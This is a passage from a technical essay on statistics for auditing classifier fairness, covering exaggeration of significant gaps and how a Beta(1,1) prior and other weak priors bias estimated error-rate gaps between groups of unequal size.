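Testing for significance is meant to guard against noise, but reporting only the gaps that pass the test favours overestimates. Suppose the true false positive rates are 10% and 15%, again with 400 and 20 actual negatives. The standard error is 8.1 points, so a gap has to reach 1.96 × 8.1, or about 16 points, to be significant at the 5% level. Every significant estimate is then more than three times the true gap of 5 points, and an accurate estimate can never be significant. The exaggeration shrinks as group B grows:

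| Actual negatives in group B | Chance of a significant gap | Smallest significant gap | Average size of significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 15.9 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 25% | 7.6 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 57% | 4.6 points | 6.6 points |

These figures treat the raw gap as normally distributed. With only 20 actual negatives in group B, the cut-off for significance depends on the test. If group A has 40 false positives, a test that estimates a common rate from both groups combined first gives a significant result at five false positives in group B, a gap of 15 points. A test that calculates the standard error from each group's own observed rate first does so at seven, a gap of 25 points.

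Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, named two kinds of error in significant results. A Type M error is an error of magnitude. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average absolute size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and sign errors almost never occur. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and sign errors when it is below about 10%. With 20 actual negatives in group B, power is 9%, the exaggeration ratio is 3.9 and about 5% of significant gaps have the wrong sign.

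The sign-error rate can be far higher in practice. When group B has no false positives, which happens in 4% of samples, the test based on each group's own rate estimates group B's sampling noise as zero. The standard error then falls to about 1.5 points, and a gap of −10 points looks highly significant. The test gives a significant positive gap in only about another 4% of samples, so roughly half of its significant results have the wrong sign.

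Even a large sample can exaggerate a difference or get its direction wrong if the true difference is very small. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points, but earlier research suggested a true difference of well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and, on average, be eight times the true size.

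Even a filter much looser than a significance test can inflate results. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that keeps a proposed change only if its measured effect is positive. If a change actually lowers performance by 1 point and the standard error is also 1 point, the measurements that pass the filter are too high by 1.5 points on average.

Statisticians disagree about how useful the exaggeration ratio is. The ratio depends on the true gap, which the auditor has to guess from outside evidence. Toffalini and Altoè (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, accept that selective reporting inflates effects but prefer other measures. One is the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant, which is the 16-point threshold in the example above. An auditor can calculate it from the group sizes and approximate error rates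 without guessing the true gap, and a reader can see from it that the audit could not have detected a difference of 5 points.

Another option is to discount each gap for noise instead of reporting significant gaps at full size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a measure that counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise can't plausibly explain, and counts a gap as zero if its confidence interval includes zero. The 10-point gap in the example audit would count as zero. This prevents noise from accumulating across many small groups, but it can understate real gaps. With 20 actual negatives, a true gap of 5 points would count as zero in most audits.

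## What a Beta(1,1) prior does to one group's estimated rate

An auditor can also reduce noise by using a less variable estimate of each group's rate before subtracting one from the other. A common choice is the posterior mean under a Beta(1,1) prior, which Ji and colleagues use throughout their study and call weak and uninformative. The prior in effect adds one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to each group's counts. This always makes the estimate less variable, but it also moves the average estimate towards 50%. If the classifier's true error rate is low, the added bias can reduce the estimate's accuracy more than the lower variance improves it.

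### Updating a flat prior

A Beta(a,b) distribution describes uncertainty about a rate θ between 0 and 1. Its density, the height of the curve at each value of θ, is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). When a and b are both 1, both exponents are zero and the curve is flat. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules!, treats Beta(1,1) as another name for the uniform distribution. Beta(1,1) has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

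Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the binomial probability of the data. The factor C(n, x) doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out. After x false positives among n actual negatives, this leaves

posterior density ∝ 1 × θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the Beta formula again, with a − 1 = x and b − 1 = n − x, so the posterior is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The same steps turn any Beta(a,b) prior into a Beta(x + a, n − x + b) posterior. Statisticians call the Beta family conjugate to the binomial because the posterior stays in the same family as the prior. The analyst can update it by adding counts.

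In the example audit, group B's 4 false positives in 20 give a Beta(5,17) posterior. It peaks at 20%, the observed rate, because a flat prior doesn't change the shape of the likelihood. But the posterior has a longer tail on the right, which raises its mean to 22.7%. Group A's 40 in 400 give Beta(41,361), with a mean of 10.2%.

A flat prior assumes more than the word "uninformative" suggests. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) averages the binomial probabilities over it and finds that every count from 0 to n is equally likely before the data arrive. For a group of 20, this means a 48% chance of more than ten false positives, which few auditors would believe of a classifier already in use.

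### The posterior mean as a weighted average

The mean of Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) is (x + 1)/(n + 2), which is a weighted average of the observed rate and the prior mean:

(x + 1)/(n + 2) = n/(n + 2) × x/n + 2/(n + 2) × 1/2

In group B the observed rate has a weight of 20/22 (91%) and the prior mean has a weight of 2/22 (9%). The estimate therefore moves 9% of the way from the observed 20% to the prior mean of 50%, a shift of 2.7 points. In group A the prior mean has a weight of 0.5% and shifts the estimate by 0.2 points.

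Shrinkage is most useful when the raw estimate is implausible. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 20 actual negatives, the raw estimate of its false alarm rate is 0%, but 20 cases are too few to show that it never raises one. The posterior mean is 1/22, or about 4.5%. With no labelled examples, the posterior mean is 50%, which comes entirely from the prior.

### Laplace's rule of succession

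The posterior mean is also the probability that the next actual negative will trigger a false alarm. If θ were known, that probability would be θ. Since θ is unknown, the analyst averages it over the posterior, which gives (x + 1)/(n + 2). This result is called Laplace's rule of succession.

Thomas Bayes had used the same flat prior in a 1764 paper, but MIT's lecture notes *Bayes Estimation* (2013) report that the paper attracted little attention at the time and that Laplace probably didn't know of it. *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) describes Laplace's memoir as the first widely read account of how to infer probabilities from observed outcomes.

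If an event has happened on all n occasions so far, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen again, as Laplace stated in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902). Counting 5,000 years of daily sunrises, he put the odds of another one at 1,826,214 to one, but added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Auditors often have relevant knowledge too. An auditor who knows that the developers tested a classifier before release has good reason to think a 5% error rate more likely than a 90% one, but the flat prior ignores that knowledge.

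### Statistical bias and variance

Over repeated samples, the number of false positives X has mean nθ and variance nθ(1 − θ). The statistical bias of the posterior mean is therefore

(nθ + 1)/(n + 2) − θ = (1 − 2θ)/(n + 2)

On average, the estimate is too high when the true rate is below 50% and too low when it is above. The prior therefore usually makes a classifier look worse than it is, because accuracy is usually above 50% and false positive rates are usually below 50%.

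Any prior that spreads its probability over the whole range introduces some bias. The proof, from MIT's notes, is that if the true rate is zero, every sample contains zero false positives, but the posterior mean is still above zero.

Adding 1 to X doesn't change its variance. Dividing by n + 2 instead of n makes the variance of the estimate smaller:

sampling variance = nθ(1 − θ)/(n + 2)²

This is the raw estimate's variance, θ(1 − θ)/n, multiplied by n²/(n + 2)². With 20 examples, the reduction is 17% whatever the true rate. Adding the squared bias gives

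mean squared error = [nθ(1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ)²]/(n + 2)²

### When the prior reduces the error

To compare the two estimators, write v for θ(1 − θ). Since (1 − 2θ)² equals 1 − 4v, the numerator above becomes 1 + (n − 4)v. The posterior mean has the lower mean squared error when

[1 + (n − 4)v]/(n + 2)² < v/n

Multiplying both sides by n(n + 2)² gives n + n(n − 4)v < (n + 2)²v. Moving the terms in v to the right leaves n < (8n + 4)v, so the prior helps exactly when

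θ(1 − θ) > n/(8n + 4)

This holds for true rates within ½√((n + 1)/(2n + 1)) of one half. With one labelled example, the range is about 9% to 91%. With 20, it is 14% to 86%, and for very large samples it approaches 15% to 85%.

The range hardly depends on n because the prior's benefit and harm both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n². In a large sample, the prior reduces the variance by about 4v/n² and adds a squared bias of about (1 − 4v)/n². The two are equal when v is 1/8, which corresponds to a true rate of 14.6% or 85.4%. For a classifier with a 10% error rate, collecting more labels therefore makes the prior less harmful but can't make it helpful.

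*Estimators*, an exercise from Duke University, derives the condition for any Beta(a,b) prior in terms of the distance between the true rate and the prior mean. For Beta(1,1), the true rate must lie within √(n + 1) standard errors of 50%, where the standard error is that of the raw estimate. With 20 examples, the limit is 4.6 standard errors. A true rate of 30% is 2.0 standard errors from 50%, which is within the limit, but a true rate of 10% is 6.0 away. This prior suits low rates poorly because they are further from 50% and their raw estimates are less noisy.

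The Cambridge lecture notes *IB Statistics* plot both errors for ten examples and conclude that the posterior mean is more accurate "unless θ has extreme values". At that sample size, extreme means below 14% or above 86%. Such rates are ordinary for a classifier. The face recognition software tested on 401 volunteers had false positive rates between 0.04% and 5.5%, depending on the group. The true positive rates of 95% and 90% that Ji and colleagues chose for their simulation are also extreme by this measure, so with ten examples per group, the prior they use would increase the error in each group's estimate. The chest X-ray network's false positive rate of 28% is within the range where the posterior mean is more accurate.

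### The size of the effect with 20 examples

The next table gives the root mean squared error of each estimator, in percentage points, for a group with 20 labelled examples. The last column gives how many labelled examples the raw estimate would need to be as accurate as the posterior mean is with 20.

| True rate | Bias of posterior mean | Root mean squared error, raw | Root mean squared error, posterior mean | Equivalent raw sample |
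|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.5 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 5% | +4.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 13 |
| 10% | +3.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 18 |
| 15% | +3.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 20 |
| 30% | +1.8 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 23 |
| 50% | 0 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 24 |

With 20 labels and a true error rate of 30%, the posterior mean under a Beta(1,1) prior has about the same mean squared error as the raw error rate would have with 23 labels. At a true rate of 5%, the equivalent is only 13 labels, and at 1% it is 4. By symmetry, the errors are the same size when estimating accuracies of 70%, 95% and 99%, but the prior biases those estimates downward instead of upward.

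If the true rate is 10%, the prior brings the estimate closer to the truth when the sample contains no false positives or one, which happens 39% of the time. In nearly all other samples, it raises an estimate that is already correct or too high. The prior raises Group B's observed rate from 20% to 22.7%, which is an improvement only if that group's true rate is above about 21.4%.

The possible gain is also much smaller than the possible loss. With 20 examples, the prior reduces the mean squared error by at most 17%, which happens at a true rate of 50%. At a true rate of 5% it raises the error by 53%, and at 1% it makes it almost five times as large. Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026), in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, also consider a measure that divides the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that a 5-point mistake counts for more at a true rate of 1% than at 50%.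 On this measure, the raw estimate has the same average error, 1/n, at every true rate, while the error of a posterior mean with any fixed Beta prior grows without limit as the true rate approaches 0 or 1.

### Two arguments for the flat prior

The posterior mean does have the lower error on average if every true rate is equally likely. In that case θ(1 − θ) averages 1/6. The raw estimate's mean squared error then averages 1/(6n), and the posterior mean's averages

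[1 + (n − 4)/6]/(n + 2)² = 1/(6(n + 2))

The raw estimate would achieve this with n + 2 examples. The prior's two imaginary examples therefore help exactly as much as two real ones would, provided that true rates are uniformly distributed.

Another argument for the Beta(1,1) prior is that it lowers the worst-case error. With 20 examples, the root mean squared error is at most 11.2 points for the raw estimate and 10.2 for the posterior mean. Nguyen and colleagues show that, for n examples, a symmetric Beta prior with a = b = √n/2 gives the lowest possible worst-case error. For a group of four examples, this prior is Beta(1,1), and the root mean squared error is 16.7 points at every true rate. But they also find that a prior that lowers the worst-case error isn't necessarily better than the raw estimate at every true rate.

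Both arguments depend on true rates near 50%, where the prior does best and the raw estimate does worst. An auditor of a reasonably good classifier has little reason to guard against error rates that high. Suppose true error rates are uniform between 0% and 20%. With 20 examples, the posterior mean's mean squared error, averaged over those rates, is then 14% higher than the raw estimate's. The two averages are equal when the upper limit is about 31%.

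### More labels

The prior's influence disappears as the sample grows. The bias can never exceed 1/(n + 2), and it falls in proportion to 1/n, whereas the standard error of the raw estimate falls only in proportion to 1/√n. For a true rate of 10%, the figures in percentage points are:

| Actual negatives | Bias of posterior mean | Root mean squared error, raw | Root mean squared error, posterior mean |
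|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +11.4 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| 20 | +3.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 100 | +0.8 | 3.00 | 3.04 |
| 400 | +0.2 | 1.500 | 1.506 |

By 100 examples, the choice between the two estimators makes almost no difference at this rate. Rarer errors require more examples, because the prior's one imaginary error has more influence when there are few real ones. A group with a 1% false positive rate and 400 actual negatives has four false positives on average. The posterior mean then averages 5/402, or 1.24%, and its root mean squared error is still 11% higher than the raw estimate's. With 20 actual negatives, it averages 5.5%, more than five times the true rate. *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* similarly advises physicists that a flat prior is safe for routine measurements with plenty of data, but that much more care is needed when counts are small and the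 event may not have occurred at all.

A large total sample doesn't reduce the prior's influence if the analyst divides it into small parts and gives each part its own prior. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) proposes a separate flat prior for a language model's chance of answering each question correctly. Suppose a model attempts each of 30 questions once and gets 27 right. Each correct answer gives a posterior mean of 2/3 and each wrong one gives 1/3, so the estimated accuracy is 63% rather than 90%. Three thousand questions with the same share of correct answers would also give 63%. The estimate approaches 90% only with more attempts per question, reaching 89% at 80 attempts.

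A Beta(1,1) prior doesn't affect the rankings that Hariri and colleagues want to produce, because every model makes the same number of attempts and the prior transforms all the scores by the same order-preserving formula. But the groups in an audit seldom have equal numbers of labelled examples, so the same prior moves the small group's rate further than the large group's.

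## What the same prior does to the gap between two groups

An auditor who gives each group's rate its own Beta(1,1) prior can estimate the gap by subtracting one posterior mean from the other. The result equals the posterior mean of the gap, which Ji and colleagues obtain by simulation, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. With xA false positives among nA actual negatives in group A, and xB among nB in group B, the estimate is

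(xB + 1)/(nB + 2) − (xA + 1)/(nA + 2)

If the groups are the same size, the prior pulls the estimated gap towards zero, which usually makes it more accurate. If one group is much smaller, the prior moves that group's estimated rate further and can create an estimated gap when the true rates are equal.

### Equal groups

With n actual negatives in each group, the two added errors cancel:

(xB + 1)/(n + 2) − (xA + 1)/(n + 2) = (xB − xA)/(n + 2) = n/(n + 2) × raw gap

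The estimated gap is therefore 29% smaller than the raw gap when each group has 5 actual negatives, 9% smaller with 20 and 2% smaller with 100. On the skin photographs, ChatGPT gave false positives for 2 of 17 actual negatives in the lightest band and 4 of 17 in the darkest. The prior would reduce that gap from 11.8 percentage points to 10.5.

The prior multiplies the gap by n/(n + 2), which is positive, so it can't correct a gap that has the wrong sign. If the true false positive rates are 10% and 15%, with 20 actual negatives in each group, the estimated gap has the wrong sign in 23% of samples, with or without the prior. The standard error shrinks by the same factor, so the estimate stays the same number of standard errors from zero.

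### When a smaller gap is a better estimate

Write k for n/(n + 2), Δ for the true gap and V for the sampling variance of the raw gap. The shrunken gap has variance k²V. It averages kΔ instead of Δ, so its statistical bias is −(1 − k)Δ, and its mean squared error is k²V + (1 − k)²Δ². This is below V, the raw gap's mean squared error, when

(1 − k)²Δ² < (1 − k²)V

Since 1 − k² equals (1 − k)(1 + k), dividing both sides by (1 − k)² leaves Δ² < V(1 + k)/(1 − k). The fraction (1 + k)/(1 − k) simplifies to n + 1, and V is [θA(1 − θA) + θB(1 − θB)]/n. The prior therefore reduces the error when

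Δ² < (1 + 1/n) × [θA(1 − θA) + θB(1 − θB)]

This condition is easy to meet. For a gap of a given size, the right-hand side is smallest when one of the rates is 0% or 100%, and even then the prior helps until the gap reaches (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half. When the groups are the same size, a Beta(1,1) prior therefore never increases the mean squared error of the estimated gap if the true gap is 50 points or less.

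The prior can make the estimated gap more accurate even when it makes both estimated rates less accurate. Suppose the true false positive rate is 10% in both groups and each has 20 actual negatives. The prior raises the root mean squared error of each rate from 6.7 to 7.1 points, because it makes each estimate 3.6 points too high on average. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes this shared bias but keeps the lower variance, so the root mean squared error of the gap falls from 9.5 to 8.6 points.

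The improvement is largest when the true gap is zero, because the prior pulls the estimated gap towards zero. When the true error rates are 10% and 15%, the error in the estimated gap still falls, from 10.4 to 9.5 points, but the average estimate shrinks from 5 points to 4.5.

A different amount of shrinkage can lower the worst-case error. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, shows that for two groups of n examples each, the estimator with the lowest worst-case mean squared error multiplies the raw gap by √(2n)/(√(2n) + 1). With eight examples per group this factor is 0.8, the same as under the Beta(1,1) prior. With 20 it is 0.86, against 0.91 for the prior, and the largest possible root mean squared error is 13.7 percentage points for Hoff's estimator, 14.4 for the prior and 15.8 for the raw gap. Hoff also shows that subtracting the best worst-case estimates of two single rates doesn't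 give the best worst-case estimate of their difference. With 20 examples per group, subtracting them would shrink the gap by 18%, compared with 14% for the best estimator of the gap.

Priors also improved small-sample estimates in simulations of a related medical problem, where each patient contributes two measurements, such as one from each eye. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) compares three priors with the Wald method, a standard approach that uses no prior. The Wald method had the highest mean squared error in small samples. A uniform prior had the lowest when the risk differences were equal, though another prior did better when they were unequal. With a sample size of 100, the choice hardly mattered.

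### Unequal groups

When the groups differ in size, the added errors no longer cancel. Each posterior mean has a statistical bias of (1 − 2θ)/(n + 2), so the bias of the estimated gap is

(1 − 2θB)/(nB + 2) − (1 − 2θA)/(nA + 2)

If both true rates are 10%, with 400 actual negatives in group A and 20 in group B, the estimated gap averages 0.8/22 − 0.8/402, or +3.4 percentage points, over many audits, even though the true gap is zero. The prior reduces the standard error from 6.9 to 6.3 points, but the bias outweighs that benefit, and the root mean squared error rises from 6.9 to 7.2 points.

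The next table keeps both true rates at 10% and group B at 20 actual negatives, and varies the size of group A. Errors are in percentage points.

| Actual negatives in group A | Average false gap | Root mean squared error, raw | Root mean squared error, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 400 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 |

The prior still helps when group A is twice the size of group B, but makes no difference when group A is five times the size. Labelling more of group A increases the false gap, because group A's estimate loses its upward bias while group B's keeps it. Labelling more of group B reduces the gap. With 100 actual negatives in group B and 400 in group A, the false gap is only 0.6 points.

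Whether the prior helps depends on the true rates as well as the group sizes. With 400 actual negatives in group A, 20 in group B and the same true rate in both, the prior increases the mean squared error of the gap if that rate is below about 13% or above about 87%. This is close to the range for a single rate in a group of 20, because most of the error in the gap comes from group B.

Medical researchers meet the same problem when they combine trials of rare events. Their software often adds 0.5 to every cell of a trial's results table if any cell is zero. According to the handbook published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, this usually biases the estimated effect towards no difference, but introduces a "directional bias" when one group in the trial is larger than the other.

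### Three audits with 400 and 20 actual negatives

The shift in any one audit follows from the formula for the bias, with the observed rates in place of the true ones.

Suppose first that the classifier raises no false alarms in either group. The raw gap is zero, but the posterior means are 1/402 and 1/22, which puts the estimated gap at +4.3 points. The full posterior distribution is more misleading still. Ji and colleagues suggest telling users the posterior probability that the gap is positive. After n actual negatives without a false alarm, the posterior probability that a group's rate exceeds t is (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹, and averaging this for group B over group A's posterior gives

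(nA + 1)/(nA + nB + 2) = 401/422 = 95%

An auditor who had seen no false positives in either group would report a 95% probability that group B has the higher false positive rate. With groups of equal size, the probability would be 50%. Cochrane's handbook warns against a similar inference from trials in which neither arm had any events. The data rule out more of the high values for the larger arm, but this doesn't show that its risk is lower, because the investigators chose the sizes of the arms and those sizes are not evidence about how often the event occurs.

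In a second audit, group A has 44 false positives in 400 and group B has 2 in 20. The observed rates are 11% and 10%, so the raw gap (B minus A) is −1 point. The posterior means are 45/402, or 11.2%, and 3/22, or 13.6%, so the estimated gap is +2.4 points and the prior has reversed the order of the groups. With 2 false positives in group B, the order reverses whenever group A has 41 to 53 false positives.

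The third case is the example audit, with 40 false positives in 400 in one group and 4 in 20 in the other. The posterior means are 10.2% and 22.7%, which widens the gap from 10 to 12.5 percentage points. Shrinkage is supposed to make noisy estimates less extreme, but here it enlarges a gap that chance has probably already inflated if the groups' true rates are similar.

### Why the small group looks worse

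The prior's imaginary error and imaginary correct answer make up 2 of 22 examples in group B but only 2 of 402 in group A. If the real error rates are well below 50%, the prior therefore raises group B's error rate, and lowers its accuracy, much more than group A's. For example, if the classifier is right in 360 of 400 cases in group A and 18 of 20 in group B, both observed accuracies are 90%, but the posterior means are 89.8% and 86.4%, so the small group looks worse. The direction reverses only when the error rate is above 50%, as when a classifier misses most actual positives. The prior then makes the small group look better.

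Whether this shift helps depends on which group has the higher true error rate. In the next table, group A's true rate stays at 10% while group B's varies. The groups again have 400 and 20 actual negatives. Gaps and errors are in percentage points.

| True rate in group B | True gap | Average gap with prior | Root mean squared error, raw | Root mean squared error, with prior | Group B looks worse, raw | Group B looks worse, with prior |
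|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5 | −1.1 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 17% | 35% |
| 10% | 0 | +3.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 46% | 67% |
| 15% | +5 | +8.0 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 70% | 85% |
| 30% | +20 | +21.6 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 98% | 99% |

If group B's true error rate is 15%, the prior cuts the chance of getting the sign of the gap wrong from 28% to 15%. If the true rate is 5%, the prior doubles that chance. Both changes occur because the prior makes the auditor more likely to conclude that the small group is worse off, not because the auditor has better information about the classifier. That conclusion is correct in the first case and wrong in the second.

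This shift can change whether a classifier passes an audit with a fixed tolerance. With the 5-point tolerance from the example audit, the classifier fails on raw rates only if group B has at least four false positives. With the prior, three are enough, because 4/22 − 41/402 is 8.0 points. If group B's true rate is also 10%, the prior raises the chance of wrongly failing the classifier from 13% to 32%.

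From a Bayesian viewpoint, the estimate is correct given the prior. If true rates really were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, independently in each group, the bias of the estimated gap would average out to zero. But these independent flat priors also imply that the groups' rates differ by 33 points on average, and that the probability of a gap smaller than 5 points is only about 10%. Few auditors would expect that of one classifier applied to two groups of people.

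Worrying more about the group with less testing can still be sensible, because twenty cases without a false alarm leave room for a much higher false positive rate than 400 do. That uncertainty is a good reason to label more examples from group B, but it isn't evidence that the classifier already treats group B worse. An auditor who reports only the posterior mean of the gap confuses this uncertainty with evidence of worse treatment.

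### The same adjustment under other names

Non-Bayesian methods can also produce the false gap. In *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, Agresti and Caffo (2000) wanted to give students a better confidence interval that they could calculate by hand. They recommend adding one success and one failure to each group and then applying the usual formula for a difference between two proportions. The centre of their interval is (xB + 1)/(nB + 2) − (xA + 1)/(nA + 2), which, as they point out, is exactly the posterior mean of the gap under two Beta(1,1) priors.

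Agresti and Caffo's interval differs only in width from the approximate Bayesian interval they compare it with. Theirs divides each group's variance term by n + 2, while the Bayesian interval divides it by n + 3. In the example audit, both 95% intervals are centred on 12.5 points, but theirs extends 17.8 points to either side and the Bayesian interval extends 17.4.

Agresti and Caffo chose this adjustment by trying several numbers of added observations and checking how often the resulting intervals contained the true difference. They say they added the same number to each group because that is simple to explain, and that there is no reason to expect it to give the best interval. A wide interval can contain the true gap even if its centre is a few points off. For example, when neither group has a false positive, their interval runs from about −4 to +13 points, which includes zero. The false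 gap matters more when an auditor takes the centre as the best estimate.

Fairness researchers use equivalent adjustments for very unequal groups. Ferrara and colleagues compare the rate of positive decisions in a subgroup with the rate among everyone else. They put a flat Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories, on the four combinations of decision and group membership. If each combination receives one imaginary person, this is the same as a Beta(1,1) prior on each group's rate. They use Bayesian inference only for small samples and Wald tests for large ones (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). The prior therefore applies when a small subgroup is compared with a much larger remainder, where the false gap is close to its maximum. They test whether a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence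 interval, excludes zero, which limits the harm from a shifted centre.

The distortion is greater for measures based on ratios. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, study a criterion that uses the ratio of each outcome's probabilities in every pair of groups. A count of zero can make this ratio infinite or undefined, so a simple baseline adds the same constant to every count in every group. When they split the Adult dataset by gender, nationality and race, the median group has 172 people and the smallest has 5. Suppose the constant is 1 and the true rate of some outcome is 10% in both groups. The adjusted rates then average 10.5% in the group of 172 and 21.4% in the group of 5, which creates a false gap of 11 percentage points and a ratio of about two to one.

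## How weak priors differ and how to choose one

The false gap between groups of unequal size depends on the Beta(1,1) prior's centre of 50% and its weight of two imaginary examples. An auditor can reduce the weight by using another common weak prior, or choose a more realistic centre based on outside knowledge.

### Centre and weight

The centre of a Beta(a,b) prior is its mean, m = a/(a + b), and its weight is w = a + b. In these terms the posterior mean is (x + wm)/(n + w), and its statistical bias is

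w(m − θ)/(n + w)

The bias is zero if the weight is zero or if the centre equals the true rate. Otherwise the bias is larger in the smaller group, which produces the false gap.

The next table compares four priors. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5,0.5), has the same centre as Beta(1,1) but half the weight. The Haldane prior is the limit of Beta(a,a) as a falls to zero. It is improper (the area under its density is infinite), but it usually still gives a valid posterior. The mean of that posterior is the raw estimate. Beta(0.2,1.8) has a weight of 2 and a centre of 10%, so it adds 0.2 imaginary false positives and 1.8 imaginary correct answers. The estimated gap is for the example audit, with 40 false positives in 400 for one group and 4 in 20 for the other. The last two columns assume the same group sizes and a true rate of 10% in both groups. Gaps and errors are in percentage points.

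| Prior | Centre | Weight | Estimated gap | Average false gap | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 2 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 1 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Haldane | none | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Beta(0.2,1.8) | 10% | 2 | 9.1 | 0 | 6.3 |

Beta(0.2,1.8) does best here because its centre, 10%, happens to equal the true rate. If both true rates were 30%, halfway between its centre and Beta(1,1)'s centre of 50%, Beta(0.2,1.8) would create a false gap of −1.7 points and Beta(1,1) would create one of +1.7 points. A prior can still help when its centre doesn't match both rates exactly. If group A's true rate is 10%, Beta(0.2,1.8) gives a more accurate gap than the raw estimate whenever group B's true rate is between about 1% and 60%.

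The heavier the prior, the more accurate its centre must be. With the centre at 10%, raising the weight from 2 to 20 reduces the estimated gap in the example audit from 9.1 points to 5.0, and a weight of 100 reduces it to 1.7. If the true gap were 20 points, the estimate would average 18.2 points with a weight of 2 and 10 points with a weight of 20.

### Three kinds of flatness

Statisticians have proposed the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors to represent ignorance about a rate. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) points out that each is flat on a different scale. The uniform prior, Beta(1,1), is flat on the rate θ itself. The Haldane prior is flat on the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), where 1% is farther from 10% than 50% is from 90%. Jeffreys' prior is flat on arcsin(2θ − 1).

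Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives the same prior whichever scale the analyst starts from. His rule makes the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well one observation distinguishes between nearby values of θ. For a single label, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and its square root is proportional to the density of Beta(0.5, 0.5). The principle of maximum entropy favours the uniform prior instead. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) explains that the uniform prior has the largest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of any continuous distribution between 0 and 1.

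A prior's shape is a poor guide to its influence. Zhu and Lu (2004), in *The Counter-intuitive Non-informative Prior for the Bernoulli Family*, measure influence by how far the prior moves the posterior mean from the raw estimate. On this measure, Beta(a,a) becomes less influential as a approaches zero, even though almost all of its probability then lies near error rates of 0% or 100%. Taken literally, such a prior means that the classifier almost always errs or almost never does, but observing one error and one correct answer is enough to outweigh it.

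Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, uses another measure, the posterior probability that the true rate is above the observed one. With one error in 40 examples, this is 73% under the uniform prior, 57% under Jeffreys' and 37% under Haldane's. For a fixed small number of errors, these departures from 50% persist however large the sample. Kerman proposes Beta(1/3,1/3), which gives 51%. Under this prior, the posterior median is close to the raw estimate, but the posterior mean is still pulled towards 50%, so the estimated gap in the example audit is 10.9 points.

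### Groups with no observed errors

The choice of prior matters most when a group has no observed errors. The next table shows the estimates for a group with no false positives in 20 actual negatives. The last column shows the estimated gap if the larger group also has no false positives in its 400 actual negatives.

| Prior | Estimated rate | 95% upper limit | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 4.5% | 13.3% | +4.3 points |
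| Jeffreys | 2.4% | 9.0% | +2.3 points |
| Beta(0.2,1.8) | 0.9% | 4.7% | +0.9 points |

The Haldane prior has no row because its posterior is improper when every outcome is the same. A prior very close to it, such as Beta(0.001,0.001), has a proper posterior, but with that prior a single correct answer would make the auditor almost certain that the error rate is practically zero.

Frank Tuyl, Richard Gerlach and Kerrie Mengersen defend the uniform prior in this situation. According to Kerman, they object to priors with a or b below 1 because these influence the posterior too much. Such priors have infinite density at 0%, so they already favour very low rates, and a sample without errors reinforces this. The three authors' 2009 paper, *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, compares priors with a rule of thumb from medicine, which gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit for the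 rate after n cases without an event (15% for 20 cases). The paper shows that, of the common non-informative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Arnold Zellner agree with this rule. Tuyl's *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017) also defends the uniform prior for outcomes with more than two categories when some counts are zero.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, draw a different conclusion from the same disagreement and recommend a prior based on what the analyst knows. With no events in 20 trials, the upper limit on the event rate can be anywhere from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on which value of a between 0 and 1 the analyst chooses for a Beta(a,a) prior. They argue that none of these priors is uninformative here, and that all are unrealistic because they put half of their probability on rates above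 50%.

These arguments concern a single rate. An auditor who wants a cautious upper limit for one group has a reason to use Beta(1,1), but that prior also produces the largest false gap of any in the table.

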